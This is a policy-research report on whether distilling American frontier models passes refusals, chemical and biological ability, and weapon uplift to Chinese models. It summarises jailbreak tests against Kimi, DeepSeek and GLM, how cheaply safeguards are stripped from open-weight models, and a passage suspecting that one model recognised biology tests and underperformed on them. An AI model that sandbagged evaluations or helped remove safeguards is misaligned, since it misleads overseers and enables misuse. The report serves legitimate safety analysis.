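A student can also acquire traits that nobody can see in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write number sequences. They removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a student on the rest. The student acquired the same preference. A student could acquire harmful tendencies in the same way.

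This suggests that a teacher's caution might reach a student through answers about code. But the effect largely disappeared unless the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. The researchers explain this mathematically. When two models start from the same weights, a small step of training on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Without the shared starting point, there is no reason to expect this.

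Claude and Kimi come from different companies and, as far as outsiders know, different base models. If so, any refusals that Kimi learned from Claude must have come from visible examples. A company that distils its own model, by contrast, can build the student on the same base as the teacher and might pass on some caution unintentionally. However, the researchers tested preferences and harmful tendencies, and refusals of weapons requests may not behave in the same way.

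The experiments make it plausible that someone who copies a teacher model by collecting its answers about programming gets few of its refusals. But nobody has published a before-and-after test on biological or chemical requests with a well-protected teacher.

### How the accused companies' models respond

Even if a teacher model's outputs contain few refusals, a developer can still train the new model to refuse, so the finished model needs to be tested. The official results come mainly from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful for biology. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI also published a shorter study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mindgard, an AI security testing company, examined two Kimi models, according to *Chinese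 AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 report based on a BBC story.

| Models and date | Tester | Subject of the requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | CAISI | General: overtly malicious requests | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94%; American models responded to 8% |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, July 2026 | CAISI | Biology | All three answered sensitive questions more often than American models; GLM-5.2 did so least often of the three |
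| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Hacking | Safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks |
| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, July 2026 | Mindgard | Biological weapons and assassinations | Both gave advice after a jailbreak |

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The 94 per cent figure is the most striking in the table, but it provides little evidence about weapons today. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it dates from May 2025, and examples in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* concern phishing and malware. TechRepublic notes that the centre ran the models from their weights. Users of DeepSeek's own app may encounter filters that this test left out.

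CAISI's newest study of a DeepSeek model alone measured the ability and running cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro but not how often it refuses, so it does not update the figure (CAISI, 2026). The joint study of Kimi K3 covered only hacking, and the two institutes ran only some tests because of how they had to host the model. For biology, the GLM-5.2 report is the relevant source because it used DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 for comparison.

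For that report, CAISI asked each model a private set of sensitive biological questions. Automated graders judged whether each answer fully complied and how many relevant details it contained. GLM-5.2 answered "at a much higher rate" than the American models and gave more detail. CAISI plotted the rates on a chart without stating the numbers. The graders did not check whether the answers were accurate, so a confident but useless answer could count as full compliance.

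Jailbreaks made surprisingly little difference to GLM-5.2. They often made its answers less detailed, perhaps because a prompt that disrupts a model's safeguards can also impair its answers. GLM-5.2 declined most requests for hacking help that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that required it to build working attacks on software and stated no such purpose. It seems to respond more to how a request is worded than to what its help could be used for. That is a particular weakness in biology, where a dangerous question can look the same as an ordinary research question.

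CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with classifiers switched on, but tested the Chinese models from their weights alone, as they would run on a user's own machine. This difference in set-up could account for much of the difference in results. In an invented example, if an American model's own training stops 60 per cent of requests and its classifier stops 95 per cent of the rest, it answers 2 per cent. A Chinese model that refuses 70 per cent and has no classifier answers 30 per cent, fifteen times as many, although its refusal training is better. SecureBio's early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that such a case is possible.

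CAISI's comparison is still realistic for assessing misuse. A person who wants help with a weapon can choose between an American product with classifiers and a Chinese model without any, and the Chinese model answers more such requests. The comparison is a poor way to tell whether Chinese developers train their models to refuse less than American developers do.

The American models in CAISI's 2025 test included gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. If gpt-oss was among the models behind the 8 per cent figure, a model can resist a common jailbreak fairly well without a classifier around it, and the lack of a classifier would not fully explain DeepSeek's result. That test was not about biology, though.

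### Mindgard's findings and Moonshot's reply

In July 2026, Mindgard found that it could jailbreak both Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The results concern biological weapons, but Mindgard reported successful attempts without success rates. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would "freely offer up recommendations" on other harmful topics and become "inventive and creative." This is worse than answering one forbidden question, because a user who doesn't know what to ask would still get suggestions.

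Mindgard wrote to Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, and published its findings on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment that month. Moonshot told the BBC it welcomed outside scrutiny, was talking to Mindgard and had begun an internal review. It told Mindgard by email that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests.

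Both companies may be right. A model can refuse nearly every direct request and still answer after a determined tester jailbreaks it. Mindgard needed a jailbreak, which suggests that the Kimi models had some safeguards. Mindgard did not establish whether the models' advice would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

### Copying, or the developer's own choices

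None of these tests can show why a model's safeguards are weak. The result for Kimi K2.6 reflects its original training, whatever it learned from other models, the safety training Moonshot gave it and the conditions of the test. To isolate the effect of copying, a tester would need a version of Kimi K2.6 that Moonshot had trained in the same way but without any American model's answers, and outsiders have no such model.

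It is hard to tell from test scores whether copying changed how often DeepSeek's early models refuse. In the Chinese-language tests, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* found that R1 refused risky questions 7.77 percentage points more often than V3, which shares its base model. DeepSeek's own further training may explain the rise. But the three American agencies say that DeepSeek used American models' outputs for both models, so copying could also have improved R1's refusals if R1 received more cautious examples than V3.

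A comparison among the Chinese models gives somewhat better evidence that the developer's choices matter. The American agencies accuse Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot of large-scale distillation, and CAISI tested all three companies' models without added safeguards. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. If copying alone decided how a model behaves, the three should have behaved more alike. Different safety training is the simplest explanation, but the companies may instead have copied different amounts from different teacher models.

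Safety training after distillation clearly can help. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* reports that further safety training raised the accuracy of R1's students in identifying risky content to 83.12 per cent and cut their rate of harmful answers to 1.55 per cent. Both results were better than those of the starting models, so a developer could make up for any safety these students had lost in distillation. The tests again covered general risks, and an attacker with the weights could presumably reverse the improvement.

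Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers do this work. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only nine of the 857 models in SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases had published safety test results at or before launch. For 813, the researchers found no safety disclosure. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests for all three of hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks. The count goes back to 2021, when many models could do little harm, and SemiAnalysis provided no equivalent figure for American companies. Some companies also test in private. Moonshot, for example, has mentioned internal refusal tests.

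Copying might also weaken safeguards indirectly. A company that uses distillation to improve a model's abilities quickly could have the model ready for release before it has built safeguards to match. The small number of test results published at launch is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with companies testing their models and not publishing the results.

More recent events suggest that Chinese developers will restrict a dangerous ability when they have a reason to. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights, so it can keep its own safeguards on the full version. These changes followed a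 Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack important infrastructure.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event that month that models' "bio ability" would soon be great enough to do harm, but the reported cuts applied to hacking, not biology. The second premise, that the receiving developer does not restore the protections, is therefore too strong as a general rule. For biology in mid-2026, it was partly true of the models CAISI tested, which declined some sensitive questions but fewer than the American products did.

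### What remains once the weights are public

Who trained the refusals matters less for open-weight models, because someone with the weights can remove them. RAND, an American research institute, evaluated several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", in the words of Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology. She said "many capable actors" could do it.

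The Financial Times, working with the AI safety group Alice, reached a similar result in May 2026. Its report appears in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times needed less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware to remove the protections from Meta's Llama 3.3, which then responded to prompts the original had refused. Altered models in the tests responded to requests about biological weapons, and a version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack. The report doesn't say whether anybody checked the answers.

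The American models Llama and Gemma lost their refusals because their weights were available, and nobody says that Meta or Google made them by adversarial distillation. A Chinese open-weight model could lose its refusals in the same way, whether it had learned all of Claude's refusals or its developer had never seen an answer from Claude.

The cost of removing safeguards probably varies with the model. A joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts it at "a few thousand dollars in compute" for Z.ai's newest open-weight model. That is more than ten minutes on ordinary equipment would cost, presumably because the model is larger. The figure needs some caution because the committees want Americans to use fewer Chinese models and were writing mainly about hacking. But a group with modest funds could afford it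 even if the true cost were several times higher.

An individual may not need to remove a model's safeguards, because altered models are already available to download. The creator of one program for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded a total of 13 million times. These are his own figures, and they don't show why people wanted the models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that making such changes once took an informed and persistent person but is now much easier for an average one. His claim is broader than Guerra's, which refers to "capable actors". Ready-made altered models may explain the difference, since using one takes less skill than making one.

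Google replied that this is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its own models before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what its models can do before release and holds back any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds adequate protections. That defence depends on the models' limited abilities, so it would not apply to a dangerous model that another company chose to release.

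CAISI acknowledges the same limitation in its report on GLM-5.2. It altered none of the models and describes its results as a lower bound, because they measure only how easily someone can misuse a model by writing prompts. A strong score on such a test is useful because many people will use the model without altering it, but it provides little assurance about those willing to alter it first.

### Closed American models give way too

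A fair comparison must include the failures of the original models. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers seeking information about biological weapons got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with success rates as high as 88 per cent, in the same month as Mindgard's work on Kimi. Since these American models can be jailbroken too, Mindgard's finding that a skilled tester can jailbreak Kimi is not evidence that Kimi is worse protected than they are.

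American models responded to only 8 per cent of malicious requests in one test but gave way often in another. The two tests used different requests, and their methods also differed. The 8 per cent came from a common jailbreak, a kind that developers can study and guard against, whereas Cisco's researchers held conversations with the models and could adapt as they went. Success rates depend heavily on how hard the tester tries, so neither figure measures how well American models are protected in general, and subtracting one study's figure from another's would be meaningless.

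People outside these studies have also obtained worrying answers. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who tests AI systems, told the New York Times that some chatbots had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some ordinary ChatGPT users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

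A persistent user can get past the safeguards of both the original and the copied models, but the copies' safeguards are weaker and lack the originals' outer layer. CAISI's biology test suggests that this difference is large for someone who uses public jailbreaks or none. It is probably smaller for a skilled user with time to experiment, though nobody has published a side-by-side run of Cisco's test on the American and Chinese models with results for each.

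The companies differ more in what they can do after a failure. OpenAI suspended the accounts of the ChatGPT users who had asked about weapons and poisons. Moonshot can also suspend customers of its own service, but it had planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, the day Mindgard first wrote to it, and the weights of K2.6 were already public. Any fix from Moonshot's review will not change the copies people have already downloaded.

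## Whether ability in biology and chemistry is copied too

The third premise of the developers' argument is that copying improves a model's answers to dangerous questions. This matters because a model that answers every such question is dangerous only if its answers are good. The disclosed campaigns targeted reasoning, tool use and coding, so the copies would have gained any ability with weapons mostly as a by-product. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, want the US government to sanction the copiers, but they admit that how much ability distillation transfers is "unclear and disputed". The copier has to combine the teacher's outputs with its own training data, and this does not always produce a better model.

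Researchers have measured the transfer of ability in one area of chemistry, but apparently no one has published a measurement for biology. Estimates for biology therefore rest on the chemistry result, an experiment about hacking, and guesses about how similar the fields are.

### How permitted answers can improve forbidden ones

Scientific ability is partly knowledge of facts and partly skill in using them. A chemist has to put steps in a workable order, judge whether a small change in conditions matters, and notice when a result makes no sense. Someone making a medicine needs these skills as much as someone making a poison. A teacher model that answers harmless questions well shows these skills in its answers, even if it would refuse any question about a weapon. Training a student model on those answers makes it produce similar ones, and nothing in the procedure limits the improvement to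 harmless subjects.

Some of the gain may come from knowledge the student model already had but seldom used well, perhaps because its earlier training taught it to give short or vague answers. Training on thorough answers can bring that knowledge out, a process researchers call elicitation. The person asking gets a better answer whether the ability is new or elicited, but elicitation alone cannot take the student beyond what it has already learned.

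A copier also gets less from each answer than the word "distillation" once implied. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that in the original technique, the student learned to match the probability the teacher assigned to each possible output. A customer of a commercial service usually sees only the text the teacher produced. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" better describes what happens today.

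Training on a stronger model's answers can even make a student worse. In *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on outputs from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models, and the students' abilities fell. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training a model to imitate example answers.) From how the losses compared with the gap in ability between teacher and student, they estimated that even an equally capable teacher would cause a substantial loss. A skilled developer would presumably notice such a loss and change its data, but a million answers from a better model may not produce a better student.

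### Measuring how much of the gap a student closes

A tester can measure transferred ability in the same way as transferred refusals, using the student's scores before and after training and the teacher's score on the same tasks. Researchers call the result the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose a student scores 2 before training and 3.6 afterwards, and its teacher scores 6. The student has gained 1.6 of the 4 points that separated it from its teacher, so the performance gap recovered is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4, or 40 per cent. A result of 0 means training made no difference, and 1 means the student has caught up. The result is negative if the student gets worse and above 1 if it overtakes the teacher.

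Because the measure is a share, it does not show how large the gap was. A student that improved only from 5 to 5.4 under the same teacher would also have recovered 40 per cent. The measure also does not show how good the teacher was, and a student that closes 40 per cent of the gap to a teacher that is weak at chemistry is still not competent at it.

### The chemistry experiment

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student model could improve at forbidden chemistry by training only on answers that a safeguarded teacher model would give. Their main teacher was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The students were versions of four open-weight models that had already been altered to never refuse, so any improvement came from better answers rather than fewer refusals. The researchers tested the students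 on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

Llama 3.3 70B, the student that improved most, recovered 38.8 per cent of the gap on average across the eight tasks. The smallest student, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7 per cent, which suggests that a copier also needs a reasonably capable model to start with. The researchers then varied the teacher and the training data, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B as the student.

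| What Llama 3.3 70B trained on | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Permitted answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main experiment | 38.8% |
| Permitted answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a second set | 33.7% |
| Openly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Permitted answers from Claude 4 Opus, a newer model | 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Answers about scientific subjects further from the tasks | 7.4% to 16.9% |
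| Its own answers, or textbooks | Small or negative |

The last row tests whether the student needed a frontier teacher. If any further training on chemistry had produced the same gain, there would have been little reason to attribute it to Claude. Students that trained on their own answers, or on chemistry textbooks, improved little or got worse. The textbook comparison is less convincing because the books stopped at undergraduate level, so they did not represent everything a determined person could find. The student was also trained on them as continuous text, whereas it learned from Claude through questions and answers.

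In other fields, a model does not always need a frontier teacher to improve. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained an American open-weight model for financial reasoning, and a version that learned from its own outputs scored as well as one taught by DeepSeek V4 Flash. Perhaps the model already had most of the skill the test required. Their company, CTGT, works on AI for finance and has an interest in showing that an expensive teacher is unnecessary. But if a student can sometimes teach itself, it would be wrong to credit the teacher with all of a student's gain without a comparison like the one Kaunismaa and colleagues made.

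A student that could train on openly harmful answers, which the teacher's safeguards normally block, recovered 50.9 per cent of the gap, against 33.7 per cent for a student limited to permitted answers. The safeguards thus removed about a third of the gain. Adding classifiers did not help much. In a separate test, Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a student taught by a demonstration system with classifiers recovered 49.0 per cent, while one taught by an unguarded Claude model recovered 47.2 per cent. This is not very surprising, because the student was learning from harmless answers, which classifiers are meant to let through.

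A better teacher made more difference than any of this. The student gained more with each new model in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's series, and a student trained only on permitted answers from Claude 4 Opus did better than one trained on openly harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More answers also helped, but on some tasks the student stopped improving after 500 examples, while on others it was still improving at 10,000.

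The figure of 71.1 per cent is measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, which the researchers kept as the upper end of the scale to make the results comparable, so the student did not recover 71 per cent of the distance to Claude 4 Opus. In the invented example above, a student that recovered 71 per cent of the gap to a teacher scoring 6 would rise from 2 to about 4.8. If the newer teacher scored 7, the student would have closed only 57 per cent of the gap to it. One of the eight tasks may also have raised the average, because a student reached about 180 per cent on it, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If this was the student taught by Claude 4 Opus, as seems likely, its average on the other seven tasks was about 56 per cent.

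The subject of the answers mattered a great deal. Answers from scientific fields further from the tasks, including biology, recovered at most 16.9 per cent of the gap. The researchers take this as evidence that the student was not merely imitating Claude's style, since the style was much the same in every field. The result also casts some doubt on Anthropic's claim that copies gain dangerous biological ability from exchanges containing little biology. If answers about one science add so little to ability in another, answers about software might add even less.

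However, the experiment does not refute the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, so the models trained on its outputs did not learn from the long reasoning traces that copiers now try to collect, which may teach habits useful in any subject. The experiment also used far less data. Its main training set contained 9.7 million tokens, whereas Lambert estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained between 150 and 400 billion.

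### How far to trust the scores

Nobody carried out any of the procedures. Instead, another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each answer, part by part, with reference answers from other models. It gave a score from 0 to 8, where 4 meant the answer was as good as the references. The references did not have to be correct, because they served only as a fixed point of comparison.

Kaunismaa and colleagues did more than most to check their grader. They showed human experts on chemical weapons 120 pairs of answers, on four of the eight tasks, and asked which answer in each pair would be more useful. The grader's choice matched the experts' choice in 88 per cent of cases. An older method that counts technical keywords matched it in 75 per cent, and always choosing the longer answer would have matched it in 72 per cent. The grader therefore did 16 points better than a rule that ignores content,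 a much smaller margin than the 38 points by which it beat random choice. Some of the pairs must also have been easy, since they came from models of very different ability.

The grading method changed the result considerably. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5 per cent of the gap by the keyword count but 38.8 per cent by the newer grader. The researchers have good reason to trust the lower figure more. When they had another model plant realistic mistakes in good answers, the keyword count detected only 10.5 per cent of them, while the newer grader detected 50.9 per cent.

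But the better method still missed about half of the mistakes, and in chemistry one mistake can ruin the whole procedure. If a student makes more unnoticed mistakes than its teacher, the grader will overrate the student, and the real gap will have closed by less than 39 per cent. If both make them equally often, the 39 per cent figure may be about right even though both scores are too high.

An average score for quality will often exaggerate progress towards something that works, even if the grader judges every step perfectly. Suppose a piece of work has ten steps, all of which must be right. A student gets each step right 80 per cent of the time before training and 86 per cent afterwards, while its teacher does so 95 per cent of the time. The student has recovered 40 per cent of the gap in individual steps. But its chance of getting all ten right has risen only from about 11 to 22 per cent,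 compared with the teacher's 60 per cent, so it has recovered 23 per cent of the gap in finished work. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which real ones are not.

Scores on harmless chemistry give another reason for caution. The researchers graded the models' answers alongside published procedures that other chemists had checked. The published procedures averaged 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6 and Llama 0.8. If Llama had closed 39 per cent of its gap to Claude on this scale, it would have scored about 1.5, a clear improvement but still far below procedures known to work.

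However, the results may understate how much ability copying would transfer today, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two generations behind Anthropic's current models and the students are old too. If gains continue to grow with the teacher's ability, today's teachers would transfer more than Claude 4 Opus did. The researchers suggest that a frontier model far above a dangerous threshold could lift an open-weight model over it too. The trend they found is real, but it covers only a few releases and eight tasks. A newer student would also start from a higher score, which might leave a smaller gap for copying to close.

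Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which uses the argument about copied models in its case for government action. But their findings are unflattering to the company, because they imply that Claude's safeguards fail to prevent most of the gain.

### OpenAI's experiment with reasoning traces

In November 2026 OpenAI described a related experiment on hacking. Like the chemistry study, it trained students on legitimate work and then tested them on skills with harmful uses. OpenAI wanted to know how much seeing the teacher's exact reasoning traces helps a copier. Each training run started with the same student model and used material from a teacher working on programming and defensive security. Some students learned from the exact traces. The others learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer normally sees.

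The training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the students imitated the teacher's work, and those with the exact traces usually did better afterwards on tests of hacking ability. In the second, reinforcement learning, the students were rewarded for solving problems. OKdiario reports that after this stage, the students with exact traces were ahead only with the most computing power OpenAI tested, and that the students that had seen summaries did better with less. Asianet Newsable makes the result sound a little stronger, reporting that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning with more computing power for working out an answer.

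A possible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only when it has room to do so. A copier with plenty of computing power might still benefit from them. The result weakly supports OpenAI's conclusion that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking ability.

The experiment also measured only the extra benefit of exact traces over summaries, since both groups of students learned from the teacher. Suppose, using invented scores, that a student scored 20 with no teacher, 50 after learning from answers and summaries, and 55 after learning from exact traces. Hiding the traces would then reduce the copier's gain from 35 points to 30.

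The experiment makes it more plausible that legitimate work in biology can teach a student skills with harmful uses, since something similar happened in two different fields. It does not show how large the effect would be in biology, where the second stage, reinforcement learning, would probably work less well because it depends on checking many attempts quickly. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a piece of software succeeded, but it cannot check whether a laboratory procedure would work. A student in biology might therefore depend more on imitating its teacher, and the early advantage from exact traces might last longer. Nobody seems to have tested this.

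### The missing measurement in biology

All eight tasks in the chemistry study are about chemical weapons, so it does not measure ability in biology. Anthropic says its research found that biological ability transferred, but it has not published that research. OpenAI has tested what further training in biology adds to its open-weight gpt-oss models, but that test does not measure what a student model learns from a teacher.

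Existing tests could be used for a comparison. The best known is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that academic and professional experts wrote about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the scores of four open-weight models on WMDP's 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
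| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% |

These scores come from finished models, so they cannot show what a model knew before it learned from another one, or whether it learned from another one at all. But they suggest that such a test would be a poor way to detect the effects of copying in biology. Qwen3-Coder is a programming model, yet it scores within about three points of the best general model on biology. Most of what the test measures seems to come from the large body of text used in every such model's original training. If Qwen3-Coder learned from Llama 4 Maverick and closed 40 per cent of the gap between them, its score would rise by 1.3 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 2 points on either score.

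A useful experiment would need to give the same student harder tasks, such as planning laboratory work or finding out why it failed, before and after training. The six students DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs and their starting models are all public, so outsiders could run this comparison at modest cost. However, R1 dates from January 2025, so the result would be weak evidence of what a student could learn from a current model.

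Transfer could be either greater or smaller in biology than in chemistry. Biology answers had only a weak effect on the chemistry tasks, which suggests that the two fields share less skill than their pairing in safety policies implies, so the 39 per cent should not be assumed to apply to both. Hands-on experience, much of it unwritten, is also important in biology, and a teacher model that lacks it cannot pass it on. However, today's teachers know far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and OpenAI considers GPT-6.2 Astra capable enough in biology to need the company's stronger safeguards.

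The ability of these teachers is itself uncertain. In his review of the release's safety document, thezvi notes that OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the newer model recognised some of the tests and underperformed on them. If so, using such a test to calculate a student's performance gap recovered would mean dividing by too small a gap, which would make the copy seem closer to its teacher than it is.

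### Why the gains from real campaigns are hard to measure

Finding out what copying has done for Kimi or Qwen is much harder than showing in a laboratory what it could do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why in a 2026 report also titled *Adversarial Distillation*. To measure the gain directly, somebody would have to train a Chinese model twice, once with the American outputs and once without, under otherwise identical conditions. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the developer's training data, and the distilled material is scattered across several American companies' records. Even with all of it, the two training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

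The result might not apply for long either, because copiers use American models to clean their data and to grade their own models' attempts during reinforcement learning, as well as to produce answers. When the teacher grades, it influences the student without its answers appearing in the training set. CNAS adds that the effect may differ greatly between short problems and very long ones.

Comparing finished American and Chinese models does not settle whether ability in biology and chemistry is copied too. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on tests of abstract reasoning. Their developers may have copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but the pattern could also be explained by their putting most of their effort into the skills that customers pay for. A high biology score from a Chinese model would be just as ambiguous.

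CNAS nevertheless believes that the gains are substantial, mainly because so many companies in a fiercely competitive market keep paying for them, which it says would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation did not work. This is a sensible argument that copying brings some benefit, but it doesn't show how much, since a company may find it worthwhile to save a few months or a few million dollars. CNAS also cites limited tests in which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on particular benchmarks.

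CNAS's comparison of data volumes is less persuasive. CNAS argues that even a third of the tokens in Anthropic's February disclosure would exceed the whole fine-tuning set of DeepSeek-R1 "by orders of magnitude". On the estimates it uses, a third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion in R1's set. DeepSeek made under 1 per cent of the exchanges in the disclosure, so its proportionate share of the tokens would have been smaller than R1's set.

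Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on the later stages of model training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, described the same difficulty of attribution in December when he explained why his company avoids distillation. According to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), he said that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly makes a model much better, but that the team can then no longer tell how good its earlier work was. If developers can't tell what caused an improvement, outsiders have little chance of working it out from test scores. Zhu was defending his company's choice, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well distillation works.

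Other specialists think distillation matters less than American officials suppose. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a frontier model's outputs give a student model an efficient start in reasoning but doubts that Chinese progress would slow very much without them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats training on rivals' outputs mainly as a way to catch up, not to take the lead. These views are compatible with Zhu's, because copying could improve a model quickly and still make little difference to where its developer stands two years later.

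Evidence that one model learned from another does not show how much it gained. *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that researchers found similarities between Kimi K3's outputs and American models' hidden reasoning, but said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". They found no such similarity to Claude in a DeepSeek model, although American agencies accuse DeepSeek of copying too. The dates in Lambert, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), suggest that Claude Fable 5 probably had no influence on Kimi K3 as a teacher. This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.

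Lambert thinks copying helps most when a developer moves into a new field where American companies are far ahead, and he gives a difficult physics benchmark as an example. The frontier model's answers provide a first set of training examples, but the developer still has a great deal of work to do after that. Advanced biology could be such a field for a company that has so far concentrated on programming. If he is right, copying could help more there than it has in coding, but the copier would have to collect answers about biology, which the disclosed campaigns do not seem to have sought.

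## Whether a copied model gives real help towards a weapon

A copied model may refuse no requests and contain a good deal of biological knowledge, but it makes an attack more likely only if its users could not have got as far without it. The fourth premise of the developers' argument is that they could not have. Testing this premise means measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other means available to them. The result depends on the person, since a novice needs help with almost everything and a trained scientist may need it at only one or two points. It also depends on what the tester counts as success, because someone can get an excellent written answer from a model and then fail to carry it out in a laboratory.

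Researchers have measured uplift with original models, but apparently never with a copy that another company distilled without permission. Their results are still useful because a copy usually has less knowledge than the original.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of this kind of laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Both groups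 had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. Staff also taught them laboratory safety, but no laboratory techniques. Participants had to work out how to do each task themselves and choose the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. The judges did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

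| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The two groups differed by only one person on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would usually have missed even a benefit that large.

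Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that novices with an AI model were 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task as those with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 20 in 100 novices could complete such a task with the internet alone, about 28 would do so with an AI model, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52. The AI models may therefore have hindered novices, made no difference, or more than doubled their success rate. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at about 86 per cent.

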